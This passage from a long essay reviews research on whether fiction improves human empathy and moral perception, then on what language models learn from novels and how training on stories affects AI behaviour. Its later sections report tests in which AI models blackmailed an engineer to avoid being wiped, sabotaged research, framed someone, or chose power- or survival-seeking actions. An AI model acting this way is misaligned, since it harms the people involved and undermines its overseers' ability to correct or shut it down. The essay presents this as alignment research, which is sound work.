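| Knowledge | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.32) | – |
| General cognitive abilities | – | .26 (.22 to .32) |
| Verbal abilities | – | .43 (.35 to .50) |

In the experiments, only the effects on empathy and mentalizing are distinguishable from zero. The average effect on moral cognition, which includes how people judge others' actions and how readily they associate themselves with moral words, was 0.08 and could easily be zero. This doesn't establish that fiction trains empathy but has no effect on morality, because Wimmer and colleagues found no significant differences between the outcomes, and 0.08 is not far below the overall average. Fewer than a fifth of the results concerned anything undesirable, such as prejudice, so the average isn't enough to settle Goffin and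 Friend's worry that stories also teach bias.

An experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, and Panero's team had 792 in total. The typical experiment in the meta-analysis had about 50 people in each group, which gave it an 11% chance. So the failed replications are good evidence against an effect as large as the 0.33 that Kidd and Castano found in their fifth experiment, but they are compatible with one of 0.14.

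Even 0.14 may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing. The average effect was 0.18 in published studies and 0.04 in unpublished ones, and the latter is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and two other checks for bias were reassuring. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that unpublished null results may be inflating the average, but that selective analysis probably isn't.

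A smaller, more recent review, Chang's *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (2026), pooled 12 of 21 eligible studies and found a higher average effect of g = 0.23, which would put the average reader ahead of about 59% of the comparison group. The two estimates are compatible, since Chang's range (0.11 to 0.35) overlaps with Wimmer's (0.06 to 0.21). The larger analysis seems the better guide, because Wimmer and colleagues also collected dissertations and unpublished work, while Chang searched for published studies and also counted texts written to encourage kindness, such as children's books with a moral.

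### A novel, a memoir and a handbook

Most of these experiments compared a story about people with an essay about something else, so any benefit could have come from the subject rather than the story form. Wimmer and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments to avoid this. In the first, participants read roughly 6,000 words on grief. One group read the opening of Susan Hill's novel *In the Springtime of the Year*, about a young widow, and another read the opening of *The Year of Magical Thinking*, Joan Didion's memoir of losing her husband. The third read from a handbook for grief counsellors.

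The 340 people in the final sample then took several tests. Besides taking the eyes test, they described what animated triangles seemed to be doing to each other, which shows how readily someone thinks in terms of intentions. The moral tests were less direct. In one, participants completed word fragments such as "_ind", which could become "kind" or "mind". In another, they saw a photograph, such as one of an elderly couple arm in arm or a man pointing a gun, for a tenth of a second and then said whether a Chinese character looked pleasant. A third measured how quickly they paired words like "me" with words like "honest".

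The three groups did not differ on any of these measures. On the eyes test, readers of the novel got 69% right, readers of the memoir 71% and readers of the handbook 67%. This counts against both Nussbaum's view that invented stories have a special power and the researchers' prediction that readers of either kind of story would do better than readers of the handbook.

*The Golden Bowl* stays close to its characters' thoughts, and Nussbaum holds that such choices of form carry moral content. *Reading Fictional Narratives to Improve Social and Moral Cognition* (2021) tested something close to this. The researchers took a published short story told in the third person from inside the protagonist's mind and rewrote it once in the first person and once from outside, without access to her thoughts. Neither of two experiments, with 258 and 262 people, found that the point of view had a significant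 effect on similar tests. A rewritten short story is very different from a late James novel, but if being inside a character's mind greatly affected readers' perception, one would expect some sign of it here.

In their second 2022 experiment, Wimmer and colleagues gave students a whole book to read in a week. The nine books were a novel, a memoir and a work of exposition on each of grief, friendship and immigration. The students took tests before reading, just afterwards and a week later. Of the 152 who started, 104 remained in the analysis. The rest had dropped out or admitted that they had not read any of the book closely. Again, the kind of book made no difference. With 28 to 40 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a small effect but had a better chance of finding a large one.

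### Warming up and training

If the small average effect is real, it could come from priming or from training. In priming, recent use of a skill makes a person readier to use it again for a while. A proofreader who has spent the morning looking for misprints will probably spot one on the lunch menu, but by the evening she may have stopped noticing them. The skill itself comes from training, in her case years of practice, and she will still have it after a two-week holiday.

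Most of the experiments tested people once, just after they had read a single short text. Priming is enough to explain any rise in their scores, because hardly anyone acquires a lasting skill in half an hour. For the same reason, we learn little about training when their scores stay the same. Panero herself distinguished short-term from long-term effects when she told The Daily Pennsylvanian that reading literary fiction throughout life might improve people's mentalizing "slowly and incrementally".

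If stories work by giving readers practice, longer texts should have larger effects. Wimmer and colleagues found no such pattern in the 70 experiments, which fits priming better than practice. But most of the texts were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, and even 6,000 words can be read in one sitting. Raymond Mar expects stories to improve social understanding only if people read often over a long time, the stories are accurate, and readers practise what they have learned with real people.

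The four-week trial by Dodell-Feder and colleagues came closer to a test of training. They asked some young adults to read classic short stories and novellas, including Chekhov, for 45 minutes a day, five days a week. Others spent the same time reading nonfiction with no people in it, such as astronomy, and a third group gave up reading for pleasure. The researchers checked daily that participants were keeping up, and had complete results for 210 people.

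Fiction readers did no better than nonfiction readers or people who gave up reading on mentalizing, empathy or social life, which included loneliness and how many people they saw regularly. The only overall difference was that the nonfiction readers scored higher on empathy than the people who gave up reading. The nonfiction readers also paid more attention than the fiction readers to a character's bad intention when judging a failed attempt to harm someone. It is hard to see why reading about astronomy would have either effect, so these differences may be due to chance.

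Participants took the final tests up to several days after they stopped reading, when any priming would probably have worn off. The result is therefore what one would expect if priming caused the earlier successes. It does not rule out training, because 15 hours of reading is little compared with a lifetime of novels, and 71 fiction readers are too few to reveal a small gain.

Some evidence points towards slower effects. In experiments by Bal and Veltkamp, which Wimmer and colleagues describe, people who read a short piece of fiction reported more concern for others a week later, but only if the story had absorbed them emotionally. Pino and Mazza gave people whole books and found that readers of a literary novel did better on two tests of mentalizing, though not on any test of empathy. These findings would be more convincing if the later experiment with nine books had shown something similar.

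### People who have read for years

Researchers can't assign people to read novels for twenty years, so most studies of long-term reading compare people who already read a lot with people who don't. They often measure lifetime reading by asking participants to tick the authors they recognise on a list that includes names of non-authors to discourage guessing. In their second meta-analysis, Wimmer and colleagues combined 114 such studies with about 30,500 participants. The correlation between lifetime fiction reading and cognitive abilities was r = .16, against .09 for nonfiction. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), .16 means that differences in fiction reading are associated with less than 3% of the variation in scores.

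The correlation may exist because fiction improves people's abilities, or because people who are already good at following other minds probably enjoy novels more. Something else, such as a long education, may also produce both the reading and the abilities. Wimmer and colleagues did not adjust their correlations for education or anything else, and they regard the cause as unknown.

Lifetime reading correlates most strongly with verbal ability (.43) and much less with empathy and mentalizing. This makes it harder to treat the smaller correlations as evidence of moral perception. Someone with a large vocabulary has an advantage on the eyes test, where the right answer may depend on a fine distinction between two words. Dodell-Feder and colleagues point out that some earlier studies adjusted for likely confounders and still found an association, so vocabulary may not explain the whole association.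 But in their own sample they found no link between lifetime fiction reading and overall mentalizing, empathy or social life.

A study of 338 Japanese students by Takahashi and colleagues shows another difficulty. Time spent reading fiction correlated at .21 with "fantasy", one of four parts of a standard empathy questionnaire. But the fantasy questions include "I really get involved with the feelings of the characters in a novel", so a link with reading novels is unsurprising. The correlation with concern for people in need, which the questionnaire also measures, was −.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation with the eyes test was .11, which fell just short of significance but became significant when the researchers allowed for one student with a very low score.

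Studies that follow the same people over time can help show whether reading leads to kindness or the other way round, because later helping is less likely to have caused earlier reading. Dodell-Feder and colleagues cite one that linked reading for pleasure in childhood with kinder behaviour later, and another that linked adults' fiction reading with later helping. But parents who keep many books at home may also teach their children to be considerate, and following the children for longer does not separate the effect of the reading from the effect of the teaching.

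### Honesty, money and animals

Wimmer and colleagues also tested whether the students in the nine-book experiment would help. After the students had returned their books, the researchers asked them to sign up for another long experiment, which did not exist. Overall, 94% agreed: 35 of 38 novel readers, 33 of 35 memoir readers and 24 of 25 readers of exposition. With agreement this high, the test had almost no room to show an improvement, so this result is very weak evidence about the effect of novels.

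Other experiments did find differences in helping, but not always in favour of literature. Wimmer and colleagues report that Johnson and colleagues gave everyone the same story, asking some readers to picture the scenes vividly and others to read for entertainment. Those who pictured the scenes were over three times more likely to help afterwards. This fits Pope Francis's view that how people read matters, but it does not show that the story made anyone more helpful than they would have been without it. In Koopman's experiment on texts about grief, the people who helped most had read a plain, true account of someone's life, not the literary fiction.

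Some stories are meant to improve conduct. *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), by the psychologist Kang Lee and colleagues, reports an experiment with 268 children aged three to seven. An experimenter left each child alone with a hidden toy after telling them not to peek, but many did. The experimenter then came back, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer for lying, made children no more honest than "The Tortoise and the Hare", which isn't about lying. The tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, in which the boy confesses and his father praises him, did make them more honest. When the researchers changed its ending to emphasize the bad consequences of lying, the effect disappeared.

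This is good evidence that a story can change what a child does a few minutes later. It is weaker evidence about prudence, because the children knew whether they had peeked and the experimenter asked them about it, so they had nothing to notice. They resemble the boy who gives up his seat because his hero always does. Since the praise seems to have caused the change, a story that praised a clever lie might have taught them to lie.

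The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua May, with Christopher McVey, compared stories with arguments in four online experiments. People read a philosophical argument for giving to charity, a story about a child whose life donations had improved, both, or an unrelated text such as a passage of school physics. In three of the experiments, participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and said how much of it they would give away. The story increased giving more reliably than the argument did. That supports Nussbaum's view that feeling for a particular person can move people where general reasons do not. But the story was about donations, which the researchers then asked for, and participants decided almost at once what to do with money they would probably never receive.

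Experiments with stories about animals show how narrow such effects can be. Małecki and colleagues, whose work Wimmer and colleagues summarise, found that a story about an animal could increase readers' concern for that species without increasing their concern for animal welfare in general. In the animal experiment that Currie lists, published by Aino Petterson and colleagues in 2022, concern did not lead to donations. If people respond the same way to stories about human beings, a novel about a widow might make readers kinder to widows without making them more perceptive about anyone else. That would be a worthwhile effect, but most experiments test readers with strangers' faces and general questionnaires, which could easily miss it.

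### Noticing without being asked

None of these experiments measured whether people who read novels for years become better at noticing what matters morally when nobody has pointed it out, as nobody did for Joan in the subway carriage. Experimenters tell participants where to look in the eyes test, describe the act to be judged in the moral judgment tasks, and name the people who need money in the donation studies.

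The closest attempt was part of the nine-book experiment. Students watched videos of a woman talking about a sad or neutral event while a camera recorded where they looked and how wide their pupils were. Wimmer and colleagues used the time spent looking at her eyes as a sign of empathy, so the score depended on what the students attended to rather than on an answer they chose from a list. The kind of book they had read made no difference. The three groups combined looked at her eyes less after the week of reading than before it, possibly because they found the second round of videos less interesting. The test was also limited because the woman was the main thing on the screen and the students had only a week to read.

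A better test would show people a detailed, ordinary scene, such as a family lunch where one guest keeps being interrupted, and ask them only to describe what happened. Judges who did not know how much each person read could count how often the descriptions mentioned the guest. Repeating the test every few years, with people who began at the same level and had similar vocabularies, would show whether heavy readers improved more than others. It would not show whether they would do anything to help the guest, so researchers would also need to watch some of them at a real lunch.

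## What do language models learn from ordinary fiction?

Language models are easier to experiment on than human readers, because whoever builds one chooses every text it trains on. A researcher can train the same model twice, once with novels and once without, and compare the results. Edwin Roland, an information scientist, and Richard Jean So, a literary scholar, did this with an early model called BERT.

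### How much fiction goes in

In 2018 OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels. Google trained BERT on BookCorpus and English Wikipedia. As Roland and So explain in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), BookCorpus reflected the commercial fiction of the early 2010s, including genres such as romance and fantasy. Computational linguists liked it partly because it contained whole books with the sentences in order. Engineers also commonly believe that the language of fiction covers every kind of social situation, though hardly anyone has checked.

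Later collections were much larger. The journalist Alex Reisner found that Meta had trained its LLaMA model, released in 2023, on about 170,000 books, roughly a third of them fiction, by authors including Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith. *Literature in crisis* (Waterman, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned printed books to train its model Claude and then destroyed the copies. The exact contents of a model's training data are hard to find out, so outsiders can only guess how much fiction the newest models were trained on.

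LLaMA was trained on more than 55,000 books of fiction, while someone who reads a novel a week for sixty years will finish about 3,100. But the value of vicarious experience doesn't depend only on the number of books. Nussbaum recommends a few carefully chosen novels, and Murdoch thought that most art was consoling fantasy. She would probably have said the same of the thousands of self-published romances in LLaMA's training data. Some of the books are presumably about robots and AI, and these may affect how a model behaves as an assistant, apart from anything it learns from them about people.

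### BERT with and without novels

BERT learns by predicting a hidden word in a passage from the words on both sides of it. Roland and So trained two versions on two billion words each. One used only Wikipedia, and the other used 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words from novels, a mixture close to the original BERT's.

They first tested both versions on Wikipedia articles that neither had trained on. The Wikipedia version guessed 65% of the hidden words correctly and the mixed version 63%, unsurprisingly, since the mixed version had seen less of Wikipedia. But the mixed version did consistently better on a couple of dozen words. Many were pronouns, such as "you", "she", "him" and "herself". Others included "know", "want", "eyes", "asks", "could", "would" and "something". A few, including "scorer" and the pound sign, are harder to connect with novels.

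To predict "she" in the middle of a paragraph, a model has to keep track of somebody mentioned earlier. Roland and So conclude that novels made BERT better at following a person through a text. Names showed the opposite effect, with "michelle" and "ronnie" among the five words on which the mixed version did worst by comparison. This surprised them, because the critic Catherine Gallagher had argued that the proper name is the clearest sign of fiction. A possible reason is that a name in an encyclopedia belongs to one real person with a set of facts, while Michelle in a novel could be anyone.

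They also had each version generate fifty sentences. The Wikipedia version produced statements about elections, chart positions and a bird's dummy nest. About half the mixed version's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. The sentences did not always make sense. In one, a character blames another "for dating people and killing the culprits", but even this sentence has a speaker, a person spoken to and a grievance.

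The difference was larger on novels that neither version had seen, where the Wikipedia version correctly guessed 54% of the hidden words and the mixed version 66%. Roland and So estimate that training on novels added about one bit of information per word, roughly doubling the probability the model gave to the right word. They then looked for the passages where this training had helped most, taking one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had at least two characters talking, thinking or touching, and most came at a turning point in the plot.

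One of these passages comes from *The Courage to Love*, a romance by Christina Tetreault. Mia is in hospital after a car accident and has told Sean to go home and rest. He clenches his jaw, "a telltale sign he wanted to argue", then gives in and offers to bring her dinner. A model trained on enough scenes like this will learn what tends to follow a clenched jaw. But Tetreault, unlike Henry James, tells her readers what the gesture means, so the model learns to predict how people interpret one another mostly from text that supplies the interpretation. It also learns the conventions of romance, in which a clenched jaw is a more reliable sign than it is in life.

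Roland and So conclude that fiction mainly gives a language model the ability to produce "plausible yet not actually real people". They think it also contributes to the voice in which chatbots address their users. This is a reasonable reading of their results, but fiction and encyclopedia text differ in subject as well as form, as do the texts in many of the experiments on human readers. An encyclopedia contains little conversation. Memoirs, letters and interviews are full of "you", "want" and "could", and might have improved the same predictions without any invented characters. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiment, people who read a novel did as well as people who read a memoir, but nobody knows whether BERT would learn equally well from both.

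BERT is also eight years old, and it was built to fill in blanks, not to act as an assistant. Later models train on far more text of many more kinds, including online arguments in which people often tell each other what they want. Novels may therefore add less to a current model than they added to BERT, or they may add something subtler that a bigger model can use. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a recent large model, perhaps because it would mean paying to train the model twice.

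The closest newer study, *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), trained a GPT-style model on nineteenth-century novels. It then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, and matched these features to 11 social and moral categories. So a model trained on little except old novels does form internal patterns that correspond to such categories. But without a comparison model trained on sermons or newspapers from the same period, it is unclear how much these patterns depend on the training text being fiction.

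### The moral of the story

A model might also pick up lessons about life from novels. Wayne Booth held that all stories teach. In *What do novels teach us?*, the literary scholar Andrew Piper (2026) asks what novels have been teaching over time. No one can read enough of them to answer this, so Piper uses language models as readers. In the underlying study, *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs*, Piper (2025) had models state the lessons of novels from the last 125 years or so, based on more than 9,000 Wikipedia plot summaries. Because a model's answers vary, Piper randomly assigned differently designed prompts. He then grouped keywords from the resulting morals by how often they appeared together, to find families of lessons and see how they changed.

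This method can reveal what plots have in common across thousands of books, but Nussbaum would object that plot summaries leave out what she values. The lessons are also the kind that Stolnitz thought too obvious to be worth learning. A model draws these lessons, and Piper openly presents them as interpretations from a particular point of view, but it would be useful to know how far that point of view differs from a human reader's.

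Wu and Piper tested this in 14 languages in *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026). They took a Wikipedia summary of one novel from each of 14 countries and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people from the matching country wrote down the moral of each of the 196 resulting texts, giving 588 morals from 588 different people. Wu and Piper then asked seven models for the morals, telling each model to answer as a native speaker from that country would. They measured how close two morals were in meaning with software that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them.

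The two largest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came closer to a typical human answer than two people from the same country came to each other. Any answer near the average would be expected to do this, so the result doesn't by itself show better-than-human understanding. If ten people guess the weight of a cake, the average guess will usually be closer to each person's guess than the guesses are to one another. Wu and Piper interpret the result the same way. The five smaller models did not do as well.

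Nearly all the models also varied less from one language to another than people did. For one story, "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper regard this as cultural flattening. Yet people from the same country agreed only slightly more than people from different countries. The average similarity across languages was 0.42, and sharing a language added 0.011, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the human variation was therefore between individuals, and one person asked to answer for 14 nationalities would probably repeat themselves too. The models' uniformity still matters, because millions of people may now ask the same model about a story when they would once have asked different friends.

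The morals also differed in kind. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o wrote in one language that self-sacrifice can bring great love, while a German participant wrote, "Fate takes strange paths." Wu and Piper had GPT-4o sort all the morals by a standard list of ten basic human values. GPT-4o found none of these values in 36% of the human morals, compared with 3% of those written by the two larger models. When Gemini did the sorting, the figures were 5% and 0.1%. The models' morals favoured widely shared values such as security and benevolence over rarer ones such as power and pleasure. In a separate survey with over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people.

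It is hard to say whether the German participant read the Korean novel better or worse than GPT-4o did. "Fate takes strange paths" is vague, but it does not turn a strange story into good advice. A model that finds benevolence in nearly every plot may be missing what is unusual about this one. Both models have newer successors, which might answer differently. The participants and the models all worked from a summary of a few hundred words, so somebody had already decided for them what was important.

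### Finding what matters among other things

The same objection applies to most tests of moral judgment in language models. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out that the writer of a test case has already picked out the morally relevant details for the model. Someone who turned Blum's subway ride into a test question would leave out the coats and advertisements, say that the woman was "struggling" with her bags, and end by asking whether Joan ought to offer her seat. Kilov and colleagues use the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to pick out the relevant features from unfiltered information, which is moral perception applied to text.

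The researchers ran two experiments with six models that were current in early 2025. The first used 12 cases from published collections. Each model listed the morally relevant features, described how important each one was and why, gave a conclusion, and identified any further information that would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer for each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without an answer key.

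The researchers based the second experiment on unpublished everyday narratives. They used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded words, and the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant details. A moral philosopher chose the best 12 cases. This time the researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people made the comparisons.

The table shows how often the raters would prefer each system's list of relevant features to the human one, converted from Kilov and colleagues' estimates. "Level" means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

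| System | Ready-made cases | Relevant facts among irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | level |
| o1 | 56% | level |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | level | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | level | level |
| Philosophers | – | level |

Four models beat the human answers on the ready-made cases, but no model did on the other cases. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at judging how important each feature was. But no model was worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information. So the models' weakness seems to be in noticing rather than in reasoning about what they have noticed, which is where Nussbaum and Murdoch would have looked for it.

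The experiments cannot show that the irrelevant details caused the drop. The models may have done better on the ready-made cases because those had been published and could have been in their training data, while the second set was new to them. The human answers were the best of several, which makes it harder to say how the models compare with an ordinary person. GPT-4o may have had an advantage in the second experiment because it had rewritten the cases. The raters could not credit a philosopher for noticing something the raters had missed, which might be why the philosophers did no better than anyone else.

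### Newer models and more noise

Some of the same researchers returned to the question in July 2026 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked whether each model gave the same answer when they added material that should make no difference. They wanted to avoid paying people to judge thousands of answers, or using a language model as the judge, since it might lack the ability being tested.

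They had GPT-5.4 write the cases and selected 1,000 of them, covering concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from family life to public institutions. Each model listed the morally relevant features of each case, first in its plain form and then with one of five kinds of noise: a sad, neutral or happy short text before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and almost always agreed that they were irrelevant.

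The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. The average similarity between a model's answers with and without noise ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical. As a baseline for low scores, the researchers compared each model's answers to unrelated cases, which gave averages from 0.57 to 0.69. A very small model from 2024 scored close to that level under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least a severe failure.

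Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by producing the same bland list for every version of a case. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on plain cases. The score can also hide a serious omission, because it averages over everything on the list. Suppose a model names eight features of a plain case. With noise added, it still finds seven, each with a similarity of 0.86, but misses the eighth, whose closest match scores only 0.61, about what an unrelated case would produce. The average is then 0.83, which is within the range that the researchers treat as stable, even if the answer is useless because the missing feature was that the patient had not agreed to the operation.

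The 2026 cases are also easier than those of 2025 in one respect. In 2025 the researchers removed the morally loaded words, whereas in 2026 they used a dictionary of such words to select the clearest examples and then surrounded them with noise. The newer models can evidently pick out a clear moral problem from distracting text, which many people struggle to do under similar conditions. But the example of the woman on the subway has no loaded word to signal the problem. It is unknown whether the newer models would still do worse than people on the 2025 scenarios, because the later study included neither those scenarios nor a human comparison.

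The added texts were short, and longer or more pointed stories may have more influence. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that long, dark narratives in a prompt can lower a model's scores on moral questions. In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), however, accounts of good deeds generally shifted models' later choices more than accounts of bad deeds did.

### Describing people and seeing one of them

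The experiment with novels and the tests of moral perception used different models. Roland and So know what fiction added to BERT, but they measured word prediction, and BERT could not have answered questions about a moral case. The models that Kilov and colleagues tested can answer such questions, but their training data included so much besides fiction that nobody can tell whether novels helped. To find out, someone would have to train a capable model with and without novels and test both versions on the cluttered cases.

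Fiction might even make those cases harder. In a novel, a character who coughs in the second chapter is often ill by the tenth. A model that expected small details in a user's rambling message to matter in the same way could give weight to the wrong ones, like the reader of James at a family lunch. This would fit the 2025 results, but so would several other explanations.

Roland and So's results are about what people are like in general, or at least in popular novels. A model that has learned this can write a convincing daughter who is worried about her mother and trying not to show it. Prudence requires seeing what matters about the particular person in the conversation. Suppose a user asks for the last train to Leeds on Thursday and mentions that she is going to see her mother in hospital. A model that has learned how worried daughters talk can add a kind sentence to the timetable, but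 a more perceptive one would notice that the last train gets in after visiting hours and suggest an earlier one.

In these tests, the researchers asked the models to list morally relevant features, so the prompt itself indicated that there were some to find, whereas the woman going to Leeds asked only about trains. The better reply to her might not contain any moral words, so a researcher who scored replies by searching for such words would probably rate the kind sentence higher.

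## Does training a model on stories of good conduct improve its behaviour?

Developers now train models on stories written to improve the models' behaviour. Another model usually writes these stories, in which an AI faces a difficult situation and behaves well. The evidence about such stories is better in one respect than the evidence about novels, because researchers can give a model an email account and a chance to do harm, and see whether it does less harm after training on the stories.

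The idea dates from about 2016, when Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison presented Quixote, a system that reads stories to learn acceptable sequences of events (Georgia Tech, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, 2016). They reasoned that a robot might learn from stories because nobody has written a user manual for being human. An artificial agent was rewarded for choosing as the good characters do and penalised for departing from the story's morals (Popular Science, *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?*). Those stories were about people. In *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, RogerDearnaley (2024) asked for stories about AIs, arguing that a good AI would be far more selfless than any human. These role models would have to be fictional, since no such AI existed yet.

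### A standard of good conduct

Anyone who commissions such stories has to say what counts as behaving well. Anthropic has done this for its model Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. The company generally favours "good values and judgment" over strict rules, and hopes Claude will combine real care with the "practical wisdom" to apply it in actual situations. It still prefers clear rules where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

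Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. *Claude’s new constitution* explains that the company changed this because it thinks a model has to understand why it should behave in certain ways if it is to judge well in new situations. Anthropic also defends applying words like "virtue" and "wisdom" to a machine, because it expects Claude, having learned from human text, to reason with human concepts by default.

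None of this guarantees that Claude will behave as the document describes, because a model can easily learn to recite a constitution without following it.

### Playing the AI from the film

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train the character into the model after an embarrassing failure. In 2025 the company published tests in which models from several developers sometimes did serious harm inside an invented scenario. In one test, an AI with access to a company's email learned that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe the AI and was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him.

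Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk. In situations unlike any of these, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how such texts usually continue. A prompt in which a man with a secret is about to shut down an AI resembles the opening of a thriller, and AIs in thrillers usually resist being shut down.

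Mark Keavney (2025), in *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories?*, had already proposed something similar. He suggested that a real situation might activate a pattern learned from fiction, not that the models believe they are in a story. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compares developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in history, with only an occasional cheerful tale.

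To test part of this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had a randomly chosen name. They infer that safety training had shaped one persona, a character the model can speak and act as, and that the model behaved worse when the prompt cast it as a different character. The result supports that inference well. It is weaker evidence about science fiction, because a model might behave worse under an unfamiliar name whatever it had read about robots.

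In the next experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave a pretrained model the constitution and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by that constitution. The stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests. The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, roughly a hundred novels' worth (a token is a word or part of a word). They then trained it on ordinary conversations and compared it with a model trained only on those conversations. The model that had also trained on stories misbehaved significantly less.

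The science-fiction explanation predicts this improvement, but the improvement doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from. Stories about gentle animals might help a child stop biting even if the child didn't learn to bite from stories.

### Stories with an inner life

Kutasov and colleagues later generated about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, that describe more of the character's inner life. The narrator explains why the AI acts as it does and how it experiences the situation. Many of the stories are simply about a difficult conversation with a user. The character sets boundaries, keeps self-criticism in proportion and stays calm when somebody is unpleasant. The researchers wanted to show what they call good "mental health", because a model's idea of a character comes largely from human psychology.

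The researchers added these stories to a collection of other synthetic documents about Claude and its constitution, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Adding them reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the collection alone. The researchers do not know which feature of the stories was responsible. They suspect that psychological health matters, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

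Training on a large, carefully made collection of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is a big improvement for training that never showed the model the blackmail scenario, but the rate is still too high to trust the model with office email. Adding more documents helped steadily up to about 350 million tokens, with no sign that the benefit was running out.

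Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's own attempts and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. They used a smaller Claude model and tasks designed to discourage harmful behaviour. The versions first trained on constitutional documents behaved better than the others at the start and continued to do so throughout.

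### Right actions, with and without reasons

The same researchers tried a more obvious remedy, training the model on examples of an assistant doing the right thing in a similar predicament. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept only the responses in which it declined. For a second set, they instructed the model that wrote the responses to think about matters such as honesty and human oversight, then removed the instruction before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but the responses in the second more often discussed why acting unethically would be wrong.

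The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right choices in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Right choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
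| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on tens of millions of tokens of correct behaviour in nearly the same situation improved the model's behaviour surprisingly little until the examples included reasons. Aristotle thought people could do just acts without being just, and a model that has seen only the acts may have learned something equally shallow, such as that the AI in this kind of story follows procedure.

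These figures are not comparable with the fall from 65% to 19%, so they don't show that the examples worked better than the stories. That fall was in blackmail alone, and it started from a model that had only light training in conversation, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was a finished product.

The advice examples are the most interesting because the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and asks what to do. In a transcript from Kutasov and colleagues, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software respond to cyberattacks without waiting for human approval. The approval rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude asks why that response went wrong and whether anybody has fixed the cause, points out that a mild spring night carries different risks from a heatwave, and suggests speeding up the approval process instead of naming a new threshold.

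About a twenty-eighth as much of this material was enough to match the largest set of scenario examples. Quality mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparation, Claude rewrote each answer after rereading it beside the relevant part of the constitution. Without that stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training.

Another reason to prefer training on advice is that training on scenarios resembling a test can improve a model's score on that test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. In a broader automated assessment of the experimental models, the one trained on advice also had the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour.

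### Raising a model on good and bad AIs

Anthropic trained models on its stories after they had already been trained on internet text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) controlled the training data from the start. It compared four models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. These documents included science fiction and film summaries, but also news articles, research papers and textbook chapters.

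Each test question offered two actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI that wanted power or survival. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing talk of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%, adding examples of bad conduct raised it to 51%, and adding examples of good conduct lowered it to 9%.

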